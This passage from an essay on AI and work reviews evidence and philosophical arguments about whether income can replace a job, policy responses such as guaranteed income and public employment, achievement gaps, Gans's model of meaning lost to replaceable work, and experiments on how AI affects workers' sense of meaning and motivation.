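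These studies compare retirees with one another, so they can suggest who is at risk but not whether retirement causes harm on average. People whose self-esteem depends on success may also have been more prone to depression while they worked. And retirement is probably easier than displacement. People know roughly when it will happen, their friends retire at about the same time, and they aren't expected to find another job. A 40-year-old who loses her career has none of these advantages and has nearly three more decades to fill before retirement age.

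Lotteries help show how money itself affects well-being, because chance alone decides who wins. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, but the effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. This is only indirect evidence about losing a job, because most winners keep theirs. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, found that winning reduced earnings only modestly, and by similar amounts at different levels of education. Winners who keep working also keep the latent benefits of their jobs, which a displaced professional would lose even with a replacement income.

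Guaranteed-income trials have had mixed results. In one US trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that stress fell only briefly and that the payments did not improve mental health after the first year.

A Finnish experiment had more encouraging results. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they could keep if they found work. *Experimenting with Unconditional Basic Income* (Kangas, Jauhiainen and colleagues, 2021) reports that recipients were more satisfied and less distressed than other unemployed people. The payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, so recipients who stayed out of work had little extra money. This suggests that having a secure income without conditions helped them, as Fryer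 would expect. But most of the people invited to the survey didn't answer it, and recipients who were pleased with the payments may have been more likely to reply.

Neither trial is strong evidence about professionals. An extra $12,000 a year can change the life of someone earning $20,000, but it would replace only a tenth of Carla's salary. The payments also ended after two or three years, so recipients had good reason to stay employable. No trial has given well-paid people their full salary for life and asked them to stop working.

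### What workers say they would accept

In the absence of such a trial, surveys can ask people what they would do. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, and sorted workers by their main motive:

| Main motive | What the worker values | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% |
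| Community | Belonging and company | 23% |
| Status | Recognition and prestige | 17% |

Most workers were motivated mainly by something other than money, and 81% were satisfied with their jobs. The four motives were spread evenly across income levels and occupations, so professionals were not unusual in this.

Jacobs also asked people what guaranteed income, as a percentage of their current pay, would get them to leave their job. Most would leave for their full salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. That share hardly varied with income (21% of low, 18% of middle and 22% of high earners). It was 21% among white-collar workers and 17% among blue-collar workers.

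Workers' motives made less difference than one might expect. The median intrinsic worker would leave for 80% of their pay, and the median transactional worker for 70%. After adjusting for income, occupation, country and other characteristics, Jacobs found an average gap of only about two percentage points, or five to six when he accounted for the intrinsic workers who refused every offer. So even workers who value their job for its own sake would typically give up a fifth of their income to leave it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can't live well without it.

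The refusals are better evidence for that idea, since nearly a quarter of intrinsic workers turned down even 120%. But some of them might accept 150%, and others may not trust anyone to keep paying. Hypothetical answers can also mislead in the other direction, because people who imagine leaving work may picture the first few months and not the later years.

Google DeepMind, the AI company where Jacobs works, supported the survey. The company has an interest in how people see job loss, though it isn't obvious which result would suit it. The finding that most people would take the money makes automation seem less worrying, but Jacobs emphasises that a basic income might not make up for everything workers lose.

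### Can income replace work?

People who think that it can't usually rely on an argument like this:

1. A job provides structure, company, purpose, status and activity as well as pay.
2. People need these things to live well.
3. Most people could not get enough of them without a job.
4. Money can't buy them.
5. They are worth more than what the job costs in time, boredom and stress.

Therefore, someone who loses her job for good and keeps her full pay is worse off.

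The benefits a job provides besides pay clearly don't outweigh its costs for everyone. Anna, an unhappy lawyer, has structure and status at her firm but dreads every Monday. If someone paid her full salary to stay away, she would probably be better off for at least a few years, and Jacobs's results suggest that many people would accept such an offer.

A tenured professor seems to be an ideal example of someone who works for more than pay. She could do much less with little risk to her salary, but she still works on Sundays. Suppose her university closed her department and paid her in full until she died. She would miss her students and her seminar. But if the university let her keep an office, a library card and two doctoral students, she might hardly notice that she was no longer employed. She needs the role more than the employment contract, and a university could offer her that role without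 employing her.

Full-time parents raise a different problem for the argument. A parent of two small children has more structure and activity than most employees and knows that somebody needs her, all without pay. Paul and colleagues found no significant difference in latent benefits between homemakers and employed people, although they had too little data to rule out a moderate one. They suggest that many homemakers are on leave from a job and still draw status from it. The children will also need less care as they grow up. Even so, it would be more accurate to say that people need useful work than that they need paid employment.

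A wealthy retired surgeon who chairs a charity and plays tennis is evidence that people can live well on money and free time. But his friends, his reputation and his identity as a former surgeon came from forty years of work. His life is therefore weak evidence of how David, who has never practised law, would live on the same income at 25.

The argument's weakest assumption is that people can't find these things elsewhere, which even Jacobs's survey gives some reason to doubt. Workers attached to their job for non-monetary reasons were more likely than others to say they would volunteer or do something similar if they could no longer do the job but had a guaranteed income. The people with the most to lose may therefore also be the most likely to look for a replacement.

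Attachment to jobs is also partly a product of custom. Plato and Aristotle thought manual work made people unfit to be citizens, and Susskind cites a law in Thebes that barred people from office if they had been in trade within the past ten years. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* gives the example of eighteenth-century aristocrats, who did not work for pay or expect work to give their lives meaning. Even today, not everyone has this attachment. Susskind cites a survey of 17 advanced economies in which 25% of adults mentioned their job when asked what makes life meaningful, and British surveys in which almost 40% thought their work made no meaningful contribution to the world. Custom may also explain why the job in the refugee camp raised men's standing at home more than cash did, since men were expected to be the breadwinners.

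If custom causes much of the harm, unemployment should hurt less when most other people are out of work too. Marienthal gives reason for caution, because the village sank into apathy even though most families there had nobody in work. But its people were poor and had been brought up to work in a factory, while aristocrats had servants, estates and a lifetime of training in how to be idle. A rich society that no longer needed much work would differ from both, and Susskind doubts that findings from today's world would hold in it.

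But customs change over generations, and a lawyer who loses her job in 2028 will have grown up with the old ones. So the first professionals AI displaces will probably miss their jobs, even if their grandchildren wouldn't.

### Guaranteed income or full employment

Governments could respond to large job losses by replacing people's income or by creating work for them. Susskind points out that the choice depends on what policymakers assume about work and meaning. It also raises the question of whether a government should favour one idea of a good life. A guaranteed income lets people decide how to spend their time, while a programme that pays them only if they work does not.

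Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues for income support. At any time most Americans, including children, pensioners and carers, have no job, so societies already know how to provide for people who don't work. He thinks more productive technology makes this easier. Google DeepMind has also studied the options. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies. A DeepMind research paper with the same title compares 24 and favours a negative income tax alongside targeted industrial policy. A system of AI agents did that comparison, so the ranking is not evidence of how the policies work in practice.

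A negative income tax pays people with low earnings and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose it guarantees $20,000 a year and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings gets $20,000, someone earning $20,000 gets $10,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $40,000. Carla would receive a sixth of her old salary while out of work and nothing once she took the job at $96,000. Philosophers who discuss whether income can replace work usually assume full pay for life, but under a scheme like this a displaced professional would be short of both money and latent benefits.

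Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants the government to aim for full employment instead of universal payments. He makes four objections to the payments (Sperling 2026, in *On AI*). Relying on them undervalues the purpose and social connection people get from work. They do nothing to keep the job market tight, and workers have more bargaining power when employers compete for them. They would use up money that could create jobs. They also miss the chance to put people to work on things the country needs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

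The objection about money is strong against payments to everybody. Giving $12,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion. A tenth of that would pay for about 5 million public jobs, if each cost $65,000 a year including supervision. In the extreme scenario in Anthropic's model, white-collar employment falls by 20%, a loss of about 6.4 million jobs. But payments only to people who have lost their jobs would cost far less than payments to everybody. Giving $30,000 a year to each of 5 million people would cost $150 billion, less than half as much as employing them.

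In 1933, when a quarter of American workers were unemployed, Franklin Roosevelt had to choose between giving people cheques and giving them work. Sperling recounts that Roosevelt's aides told him cheques could cost much less, but that he chose work programmes to preserve people's self-respect. Participants in one of them, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that work helped participants more than cash would have, because they also received pay, food and housing during a depression.

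Others have proposed similar programmes. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), Congressman Greg Casar calls for mass public employment funded by taxing AI. In *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, Sperling and Waldman (2026) propose national service for young people who can't get a first job. That might suit David well, since a year of service would give him colleagues, a timetable and something to put on his CV.

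The two approaches can be combined. The refugees' job took only about seven and a half hours a week, so people may not need full-time work to get much of the benefit. A negative income tax would let them live on a part-time wage. But public jobs would have to be useful. Hussam and colleagues told their workers that aid organisations needed the data. A job that exists only to keep people busy might give them a timetable but no sense of purpose.

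Public jobs would be least effective at restoring professional purpose. A former lawyer who works in a care home would have colleagues, a routine and people who depend on her, and she might come to prefer the work. But if she misses being good at law, neither the job nor a cheque can give that back to her.

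## How a worker can keep the job and lose its purpose

Ben, the lawyer who used to draft agreements and now approves drafts written by software, still has a timetable, colleagues, clients and the right to call himself a lawyer. He has nearly everything Jahoda thought a job provides, and he earns more than before. Yet he feels that his work has less point than it used to. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *AI won’t steal your job, just make it meaningless* that people have exaggerated the threat of mass unemployment and should worry more about technology that leaves jobs in place but takes away what gives them purpose. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) makes a similar argument and calls the risk "mass demoralization".

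Philosophers and economists explain Ben's loss differently. They also disagree about whether a worker loses anything when software could do her work but nobody uses it.

### Meaning, satisfaction and identity

Meaningful work is work that the worker experiences as valuable, significant or purposeful. It is different from enjoying a job, identifying with a profession, having a calling or achieving something, although people often confuse it with these. A person can have any one of the five without the other four.

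| | What it is | Someone who has only this |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful work | The worker experiences the work as valuable, significant or purposeful | A student spends the summer registering blood donors. She knows that blood saves lives, but the job bores her, anyone could do it, and she has no wish to do it again. |
| Job satisfaction | The worker likes the job overall | An analyst writes easy reports that she is sure nobody reads. She likes the pay, the short hours and her colleagues, and she thinks of herself mainly as a climber. |
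| Professional identity | The worker sees the occupation as part of who they are | A solicitor from a family of solicitors can't imagine being anything else. He never felt drawn to the law, dislikes his job and spends it on forms that he thinks are useless. |
| Calling | The person feels meant to do a certain kind of work | David, the unemployed law graduate, feels he was meant to defend people in court, but he has no job and doesn't yet think of himself as a lawyer. |
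| Achievement | A person brings about a difficult and worthwhile (or at least harmless) result by effort and skill | A lawyer wins a very hard case between two equally rich companies. She thinks the result makes no difference to anyone, hates the job and is about to leave the law. |

Professional purpose is narrower than meaningful work. The student at the blood bank can't have it, however useful she is, because she isn't practising a skilled occupation. Ben could lose it if he stopped practising his skill, or if practising it stopped making a difference.

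Research on AI and work doesn't always separate satisfaction from meaning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how automatable jobs are with how workers rate them. In estimates from 2013, the most automatable jobs tended to have low satisfaction and little meaning. That pattern is gone in the 2023 estimates, which account for language models, and work such as teaching and therapy now looks exposed too. But the paper averages satisfaction and meaning into one score. The contented analyst and the bored student could get the same score, although automation would make the analyst lose a pleasant life and the student lose a sense of being useful.

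Many philosophers also think that feeling that work is meaningful does not make it so. Susan Wolf argues that an activity gives meaning to a life only if the person cares about it and it is worth caring about. A lawyer who takes pride in her contracts, unaware that her client is a fraud, finds her work meaningful, but on Wolf's account she is mistaken.

### The achievement gap

In 2021 Danaher and another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, argued that automation can take away people's chances to achieve things at work. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, examines their argument, which goes roughly like this:

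1. Achievement is an important part of what makes work meaningful.
2. The size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how far the worker's own actions caused it, what it cost her in effort, time or training, and how freely she took it on.
3. Automation tends to leave people with less valuable tasks, to reduce what they have to put in, and to weaken the link between their actions and the result.
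4. Automation therefore creates "achievement gaps", places where people could once achieve something at work and no longer can.

Therefore, automation makes work less meaningful, even for people who keep their jobs.

How much purpose a worker loses depends on the role she ends up in. A lawyer who decides what a deal must accomplish and uses software to draft the contract is supervising the software, and she can still take credit for a good deal. If she spends her days fixing the software's templates, she is only maintaining a tool that does the valuable work. She could also end up following the software's instructions about which clients to phone and what to say.

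Danaher and Nyholm think supervisors lose the least, but even they can lose something. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, developed its own strategies. Its engineers could be proud of the program, but they had not come up with its winning moves.

Ben's case is somewhere in between. Suppose he reads a draft for ten minutes and spots an error that would have cost the client millions. This takes him little effort, but he needed fifteen years of experience to see the problem, so it may well be an achievement. If he approves the next 200 drafts without changing a word, it is hard to say what he has achieved in any of them. As the software improves, he will spend more of his weeks approving drafts unchanged.

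Scripter distinguishes two versions of Danaher and Nyholm's argument. He accepts the weak version, that some opportunities for achievement will disappear. The strong version, that there will be fewer opportunities overall, also requires the premise that automation destroys more of them than it creates. He thinks Danaher and Nyholm have not given enough reason to believe that premise.

Automation can create opportunities by helping less skilled people do something valuable, which Scripter calls achievement spread. If AI helps with diagnosis, a few specialists at famous hospitals lose their advantage, but many ordinary doctors can save patients they would have lost. Automation can also free time for other difficult work, which he calls an achievement swap. Economists, for example, once spent much of their time on laborious calculations. Statistical software took these over, and economists now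 spend the time designing better models, which is also hard and which one economist he quotes enjoys more.

An obvious objection is that a result that comes too easily isn't an achievement. Scripter imagines a device that lets anyone cure any illness by touch. Its users would do a great deal of good, but curing people would be no more of an achievement than switching on a light. He replies that real doctors are not in this position in the near and medium term, because diagnosis is only one of their tasks and the others are still hard. This is a good reply about software that only diagnoses, but it becomes weaker with each further task that AI takes over.

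Swaps also depend on what employers do with the time that AI saves. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, most chatbot users spent it on other parts of their job, which might have been negotiation or paperwork. Ben's firm could have asked him to spend his free hours with clients, but it gave him more drafts to approve. Scripter regards whether gains will outweigh losses as a question for empirical research.

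Some of what looks like lost achievement may be lost control. Danaher and Nyholm use the example of warehouse workers who follow a route chosen by an algorithm. Scripter doubts that choosing the route was ever much of an achievement, and thinks the workers' real complaint is that a scanner directs and records their every move. He calls this an autonomy gap. The difference affects the remedy, because a prize for the fastest worker might restore some sense of achievement but would leave the scanner in place. Similarly, a law firm that times how long Ben spends on each draft would reduce his autonomy even if every draft were excellent.

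Another critic, Tigard, accepts that automation threatens achievement. In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, he disputes Danaher and Nyholm's claim that the loss mirrors the "responsibility gaps" that arise when nobody is to blame for what a machine does. He objects to how they classify the problem, so his argument gives Ben little comfort.

### Meaning as taking part in a practice

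Other philosophers hold the practice view, on which the most meaningful work is an open-ended activity rather than an achievement. People doing such work keep working out what it is to do it well. Practising law is open-ended in this way, even though a lawyer finishes each contract, and so are research, teaching and caring for patients.

Defenders of this view have two main arguments against putting achievement first. The first is that an achievement has to end in a result, so activities that never end can't be achievements, yet they seem to be among the most meaningful things people do. The second is that when a result does matter, it matters because of the practice it belongs to. Winning an appeal is meaningful to a defence lawyer because it is part of trying to secure justice for her clients, not just because she won.

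The two views imply different remedies for Ben. If he misses achievement, the firm could give him harder deals and put his name on them. If he misses the practice of drafting, credit won't help, because he would still not be working out how to write a good agreement. The firm could instead let him write the first draft and use the software to critique it. The contract might take longer and be no better, but he would be practising his profession again.

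The practice view also implies that maintaining or supervising a machine is not necessarily a step down. Looking after a complicated system can be more varied than repeating one simple task. Whether the change is a step down depends on how much say workers have in shaping the job that remains.

Its defenders go further and argue that the most meaningful work can't be automated, because a machine can follow a procedure only if someone has defined the steps, and in a real practice the steps are always open to revision. This looks too optimistic, since nobody gave AlphaGo the steps of a winning strategy, and its play surprised both professional players and its own designers. A more defensible claim is that people can still do something that a machine does well. But employers pay for contracts, and a client who needs one quickly cares little whether anyone took part in a practice to produce it,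 so the practice of law could survive automation while few people earn a living from it.

### Whether something else can make up for the loss

Ben could look for meaning outside his job, perhaps by coaching a football team or drafting leases for a housing charity at weekends. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, considers the same suggestion for people who lose their jobs to AI while most others still have theirs. Some people say that these workers can find other sources of meaning, and some add that those sources would be better because they come without bosses, hierarchies and compulsory hours.

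Scripter accepts that attachment to jobs comes partly from custom, but thinks this doesn't help people who lose their jobs while the custom lasts. The meaning of their work is "embedded" in a society where being unemployed changes how others see them and how they see themselves. It is also "thick", meaning they have built it up over many years.

He explains thickness by drawing on philosophers who link meaning to a person's history. Samuel Mortimer argues that work becomes meaningful through the worker's commitment to it. Christine Korsgaard describes a practical identity as a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Bernard Williams used the term "ground projects" for the projects that give someone a reason to go on living.

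Suppose Ben decided to become a lawyer at 17, after a solicitor saved his parents' home, and has spent the twenty years since then getting good at it. The charity could offer him work as useful, skilled and sociable as his old work. But he hasn't spent twenty years on the new work, and he can't become committed to it just by deciding to. Scripter compares losing a career with grief. A widow may make close friends and live happily without those friends replacing her husband.

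Some losses may therefore have no substitute, but the people who suffer them don't necessarily end up with worse lives. Scripter allows that people can form new identities and projects, though the change may be slow and some never manage it. This is compatible with *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, which concludes that a life without paid work loses particular sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough.

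The argument also applies much more to some professionals than to others. Anna had disliked law for years before her firm dismissed her, so she had little purpose to replace. The argument applies only indirectly to Ben, because he still has his job. He may go on thinking of himself as a lawyer, which would soften the loss. But that could also prolong the loss because, unlike a dismissed lawyer, he may never feel that he has to find something else.

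### Gans's model of replaceable workers

Danaher and Nyholm's argument and the practice view both explain Ben's loss by a change in what he does. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans describes how workers could lose meaning while doing the same work as before. He assumes that people value both producing something useful and knowing that it depended on them. It depended on a worker to the extent that her work is more valuable than the fallback, meaning what would exist without her. That difference in value is her attributable contribution.

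The following formula is a simplification and not Gans's own notation:

utility = wage + aV + b(V − F)

V is the value of the work and F is the value of the fallback as the worker sees it. The number a measures how much she cares that the work is useful, and b measures how much she cares that it depended on her.

Suppose a lawyer writes contracts worth 100 each to the firm and receives 50 for each of them. If she didn't write them, an overworked colleague would produce something worth 20. Then a company demonstrates software that could write contracts worth 90. Her firm doesn't buy it, and she carries on as before. If a and b are both 0.1, her utility changes as follows:

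| Per contract | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 50 | 50 |
| Meaning from useful output, aV | 10 | 10 |
| Meaning from her own contribution, b(V − F) | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 61 |

She is 7 units worse off, although her pay and her contracts haven't changed.

In an earlier abstract of the paper, Gans emphasised public demonstrations, which make people aware that a machine could do the work. The current abstract, dated August 2026, emphasises the capability itself, which can reduce meaning even if no firm ever uses it. The lawyer's case fits both versions, since the software works and she knows about it. SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes the earlier version in more detail.

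Who bears the loss depends on pay. If the lawyer could get another job worth 68 to her, the firm has to raise her pay to 57 to keep her, and it bears the whole loss of 7. If it raises her pay only to 53, she loses 4 and the firm loses 3. If she is tied to an old contract at 50, she loses all 7. Even full compensation only shifts the loss to the firm and doesn't restore the meaning of her work.

Most professionals seem unlikely to get a raise that fully makes up for the lost meaning. The lawyer can demand more only if she has a better alternative, and the same software makes the work at other law firms less meaningful too, so she might have to threaten to leave the profession. The software also gives her employer an alternative to her, which tends to push her pay down.

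If pay does rise, the software can become worth buying without getting any better, only because the demonstration made the lawyer more expensive. Suppose the software costs 45 per contract to run, before any licence fee. At first, the firm makes 100 − 50 = 50 on each of the lawyer's contracts and would make 90 − 45 = 45 with the software, so it wouldn't use the software even if the licence were free. Once the firm has to pay her 57, it makes only 43 on each of her contracts, so it would pay up to 2 per contract for a licence.

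If the developer charges the full 2, the firm ends up with 43 instead of 50. The lawyer is no worse off, provided she finds another job worth 68 to her. The firm loses 7 and the developer gains 2, so together they are 5 worse off than if nobody had known about the software. This is a form of so-so automation, because the firm switches to a machine that doesn't produce more than the person it replaces.

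A law firm that had built the software for its own use would have noticed that it would lose 7 and gain nothing by announcing it. An outside developer has no reason to care about that loss, because it falls on other people. Gans calls this a "meaning externality". An externality is a harm that someone imposes on others without paying for it, as a factory does when it pollutes a river.

Developers may therefore spend too much on publicity. It can raise the licence fee by making lawyers feel more replaceable, but it doesn't benefit clients by improving their contracts, as better software does. In the example, the developer can't sell a licence until the lawyer's loss of meaning exceeds 5. If she has only vaguely heard of the software and feels a loss of 3, a well-publicised demonstration could be more profitable than another year of engineering.

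According to SmarterArticles, the model also implies that a once-meaningful task can become a burden, because doing it constantly reminds the worker that a machine could do it. Firms would then have more reason to automate it than a similar task nobody ever cared about. This is an extreme case in the simplified formula. With a and b at 0.1, the meaning the lawyer gets from the task would become negative only if the software's contracts were worth more than 200, over twice as much as hers.

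All of these results depend on b, which nobody can infer from a worker's pay. If professionals rarely think about what would happen without them, b is close to zero and so is the loss. The model also leaves out some benefits of demonstrations. A student who sees what the software can do may choose a different career, and a client may learn that she has been paying too much.

### A doctor, a colleague and a chess player

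Suppose a doctor studies a scan and finds a small tumour, and the patient recovers. She then learns that the hospital owns software, not yet switched on, that would also have found the tumour. On Danaher and Nyholm's account, the software does not diminish her achievement, because the result was valuable, she caused it, and doing so took years of training. On Gans's account, she contributed little, because the patient would probably have recovered without her.

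Most people would say that she saved the patient, just as a swimmer who pulls a child from the sea has saved him even if a lifeguard was about to jump in. This suggests that credit for a past act doesn't depend much on whether someone or something else would have done it. But the doctor also has to decide how she feels about the next thousand scans. Her effort on those is unnecessary if the hospital could switch the software on tomorrow, and Danaher and Nyholm accept that people can't make an achievement greater by making a task needlessly hard. A climber has a good reason to refuse the cable car, because the point is to climb, but a doctor needs a better reason to refuse the software. The two accounts therefore disagree about the scan she has already read, but they may largely agree about future ones.

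In Gans's model, a doctor who does use the software can even find her work more meaningful. Suppose a rural doctor's diagnoses are worth 60, and without her, her patients would get care worth 20. With the software, her diagnoses are worth 100, but the software's diagnoses would be worth 90 without her. If the weights she places on being useful (a) and on her own contribution (b) are both 0.1, the meaning she gets from being useful rises from 6 to 10, the meaning from her own contribution falls from 4 to 1, and the total rises from 10 to 11. If b is 0.2, the total falls from 14 to 12. Whether the software makes doctors' work more meaningful could therefore depend on how much they care about being the one who cured their patients, relative to how much they care about the patients getting well.

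Good colleagues have always made professionals replaceable, which is a problem for Gans's account. If the doctor is ill, an equally good colleague can read the scan. F then equals V, so her attributable contribution is zero. But few doctors think their work is pointless because the hospital employs other good doctors. Danaher and Nyholm's account handles this case easily. Scripter adds that healing is not a competition, so a doctor in rural West Virginia achieves no less because doctors in New York are just as good.

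Gans's account can also explain the case if the fallback covers the whole day instead of a single scan. Suppose each doctor can read 40 scans a day. If one stays at home, the other can take over her most urgent scans, but 40 scans will still go unread, so neither doctor can fully replace the other for a day. Software could read all 80, which helps to explain why AI might threaten people who never minded working alongside their equals.

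The explanation fails if equally good people could do the same job. A young lawyer who beat fifty equally able applicants to her post can't say the work would have gone undone without her. If she still finds her contribution meaningful, either she cares about what she did rather than what would have happened otherwise, or she is mistaken about how much depended on her.

Chess players seem to be the best evidence that people can live with superior machines. Engines have been stronger than any human for years, but people still study, compete and follow the world championship. This fits the practice view, since the engine's strength doesn't stop anyone from taking part. It is also consistent with Gans's account, because spectators want a contest between people. An engine can't supply that, so it is a poor fallback even though it plays better moves.

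Being the best human does not console every player. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles at Go, retired in 2019, three years after AlphaGo beat him. He said that he would not be at the top even if he became the number one. He apparently wanted to be the best at Go, including against machines.

Most professionals are also more like the assistants who help chess players prepare than like the players themselves. A grandmaster's assistant used to search for new opening moves. An engine now finds better ones in minutes, and the grandmaster doesn't care where they came from. Similarly, a client usually wants a sound contract and doesn't care to watch a lawyer write it. Judges and therapists are more like the players, if people value having a human in those roles.

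### Meaning that rests on a mistake

According to SmarterArticles, Gans counts all the meaning workers experience as part of their welfare, even if it rests on a belief that a truthful demonstration would show to be false. This is controversial because it seems to treat ignorance as a benefit. Whether a worker loses something when a false belief ends depends partly on whether the belief was once true.

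Until the software existed, the doctor correctly believed that her patients depended on her. She would be wrong to go on believing this afterwards, but she has lost more than an illusion. She once made a difference that she no longer makes, and she learned this from the demonstration.

A civil servant might spend ten years writing briefings that no minister reads, and find the job meaningful because he thinks he is shaping policy. Then his department tests software that can write the same briefings, somebody asks who needs them, and he learns that no minister reads them. Anyone who measures welfare by how people feel will say he has lost a great deal, since he was happy last week and is miserable now.

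But he presumably wanted to shape policy, not just to feel that he did. On Wolf's account, his work lacked meaning all along. He would probably also rather know, because he can now spend the next ten years on something useful. It seems most reasonable to count his distress as a harm and the ten wasted years as a much larger one, but not to say the software took away a contribution he never made. Gans's measure gets this case wrong if it treats the discovery as the whole loss.

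Workers can also underestimate how much depends on them. If the lawyer watches a carefully staged demonstration, she might conclude that the software could write contracts worth 90 when it could manage only 30. The meaning she gets from her own contribution would then fall from 8 to 1. With accurate information it would fall only to 7, so six of the seven units she loses come from her mistake. Carla, who is losing sleep because she reads every week that software will soon do her job, may be losing meaning in the same way. An honest account of what the software can't yet do would restore most of that meaning, but it would not help the doctor, because the software in her hospital works.

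## What studies find about AI and the meaning of work

Gans's model implies that professionals can find their work less meaningful once they know software could do it, even if they still do it themselves. Researchers have tested related ideas in experiments that change what people believe about AI or how they use it, and in surveys that compare AI users with other workers. Most of the experiments find some loss of meaning or motivation, but the surveys have so far found little sign of such a loss.

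### The slogan experiment

In early 2025, Nikolova and colleagues asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to help choose a slogan for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Participants first rated how meaningful they found this task, from 1 to 7, and then judged how creative and persuasive three slogans were. Half of them read that a marketing professional had written the slogans and half that AI marketing software had, but the slogans were the same. Afterwards, participants rated the task's meaning again, and the researchers invited them to suggest their own slogan.

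The table shows the difference that the AI label made in the two countries combined. The ranges are based on the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI label | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the task's meaning (7-point scale) | −0.087 points | −0.171 to −0.003 |
| Share offering their own slogan | −3.4 percentage points | −6.1 to −0.7 |
| Trust in the author's creative ability (5-point scale) | −0.38 points | −0.45 to −0.32 |
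| Rating of the slogans' creativity (5-point scale) | −0.09 points | −0.15 to −0.04 |

The large fall in trust shows that people noticed the label. The loss of meaning is small, at 0.07 standard deviations, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. Chance could explain the result in either country alone. When final ratings are compared after adjusting for first ratings, the effect shrinks to 0.05 standard deviations and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

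At least in the Netherlands, doing the task lowered its perceived meaning much more than the AI label did. Participants who thought a professional had written the three slogans about water rated the task 0.47 points less meaningful afterwards than before, more than five times the effect of the label. People may find judging such slogans disappointing regardless of who wrote them.

The effect on effort is larger. About 26% of all participants offered a slogan, so a fall of 3.4 points means the label put off roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have offered one. The fall was 4.4 points in the Dutch sample and about half a point in the American one, where it could easily be due to chance. But the difference between the countries could also be due to chance, so this is not good evidence that the Dutch mind AI more than Americans do.

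People thought less of the AI's slogans, which should have given them more reason to think they could do better, yet they offered fewer of their own. They may have felt that an amateur's ideas weren't needed when software can produce as many as the campaign wants, or they may not have wanted to help a campaign that used AI. Nikolova and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate explanations such as fear of replacement and a weaker sense of ownership. Nobody in the experiment worked with AI, and only about half the participants had a job.

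Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found that people typed more in return for a story's ending when they knew that AI had written the story. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half were led to believe that Brown had written it, and the other half knew that AI had. Those who knew rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. To read the ending, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or a few minutes of typing. Those willing to type for at least a minute read the ending and then copied out a text for one minute. Among them, those who knew that AI had written the story typed 19% more words.

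Both results may be right, because typing and inventing a slogan take different kinds of effort. Learning that a machine wrote something might make people's own ideas seem unnecessary without slowing their typing. The slogan result is better evidence about voluntary effort at work because it covers all participants, while the typing result covers only those who had agreed to type.

### Experiments on working with AI

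Using AI for one task can affect how people feel about the next. Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with more than 3,500 people. Some participants used AI for a first task, such as drafting an email or a performance review, and then did a different task without it. Others did both tasks unaided (Fortune, 2025). AI improved the first piece of work, making performance reviews, for example, longer and more analytical. But when people who had used AI moved on to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (the wish to do a task for its own sake) fell by 11% on average, and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed fairly steady among people who had worked without AI throughout.

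On a seven-point scale, an 11% fall would take someone from 5 to about 4.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI removes the demanding parts of a task, which are often what makes it stimulating. This might explain why people were bored while using AI, but it explains less well why they were bored afterwards, when they did the demanding parts themselves. Participants also felt less in control while using AI but regained that feeling when they worked alone, so a lack of control can't fully explain the later boredom either. Perhaps ordinary writing feels slow after AI has done some of it. Wu and colleagues warn that repeated boredom could lead to burnout, but their experiments followed people from one task to the next, not over months.

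The effect of AI also seems to depend on how much of the work people leave to it. A Penn State team gave writing tasks to about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. When people had AI write the text and copied it, they felt nearly 20% less ownership of the work and found it 10% less meaningful.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) tested a way of working much like that of Ben, the lawyer who approves drafts written by software. In the study, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT on a second day. Each student was randomly assigned to one of three ways of working with ChatGPT. In the first, ChatGPT did everything from the initial idea to the final edit, and the student only accepted or rejected the results. In the second, the student came up with the idea and the outline, and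 ChatGPT drafted and edited the story. In the third, the student and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

Students who could only approve ChatGPT's work were the least satisfied on the second day and expressed less pride in their stories. They had rated the flexibility of writing alone at 5.10 out of 7, but rated approving at 4.31. One described feeling "super removed from the content of the story". Approving took no less time than the other two ways of working, and the stories scored 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale than when students and ChatGPT worked together throughout. Students who had written the best stories by themselves did particularly badly when they could only approve.

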